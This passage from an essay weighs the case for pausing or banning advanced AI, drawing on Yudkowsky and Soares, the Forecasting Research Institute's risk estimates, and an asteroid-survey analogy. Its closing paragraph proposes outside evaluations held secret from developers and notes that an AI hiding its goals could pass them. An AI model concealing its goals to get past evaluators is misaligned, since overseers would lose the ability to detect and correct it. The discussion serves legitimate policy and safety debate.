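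The same calculation shows why others object. If the pause would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 7.5%. Nobody has tested how much a pause would help, and some opponents think it would only delay the same problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk was below both thresholds and the median concerned participant's was above both, so the two groups would disagree about the pause whichever threshold applied. The calculation also needs a probability, and an untested theory gives little basis for estimating one.

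Critics of precaution add that if an untestable prediction of disaster were enough to justify drastic measures, people would have to obey everyone who predicts doom. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's ideas are a poor basis for public policy. The usual reply is that people can investigate a danger before they take drastic measures. When astronomers realised that an asteroid could devastate the Earth, governments paid for telescopes to look for asteroids rather than moving everyone underground, and the risk turned out to be small.

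This supports modest precautions more clearly than the international ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. They could answer that an asteroid survey works because asteroids don't hide, and that by the time a survey of AI finds something, it may be too late to act. Their case for a ban therefore depends on how likely a dangerous AI is to give no warning, and critics can reasonably ask for evidence about that likelihood too.

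A company could also agree not to train a more capable model until its current model's safety training carries over to situations that an outside evaluator has kept secret. If the optimists are right, the company should usually pass and lose little time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it might fail while people can still correct the AI, although an AI that hid its goals well enough would pass.
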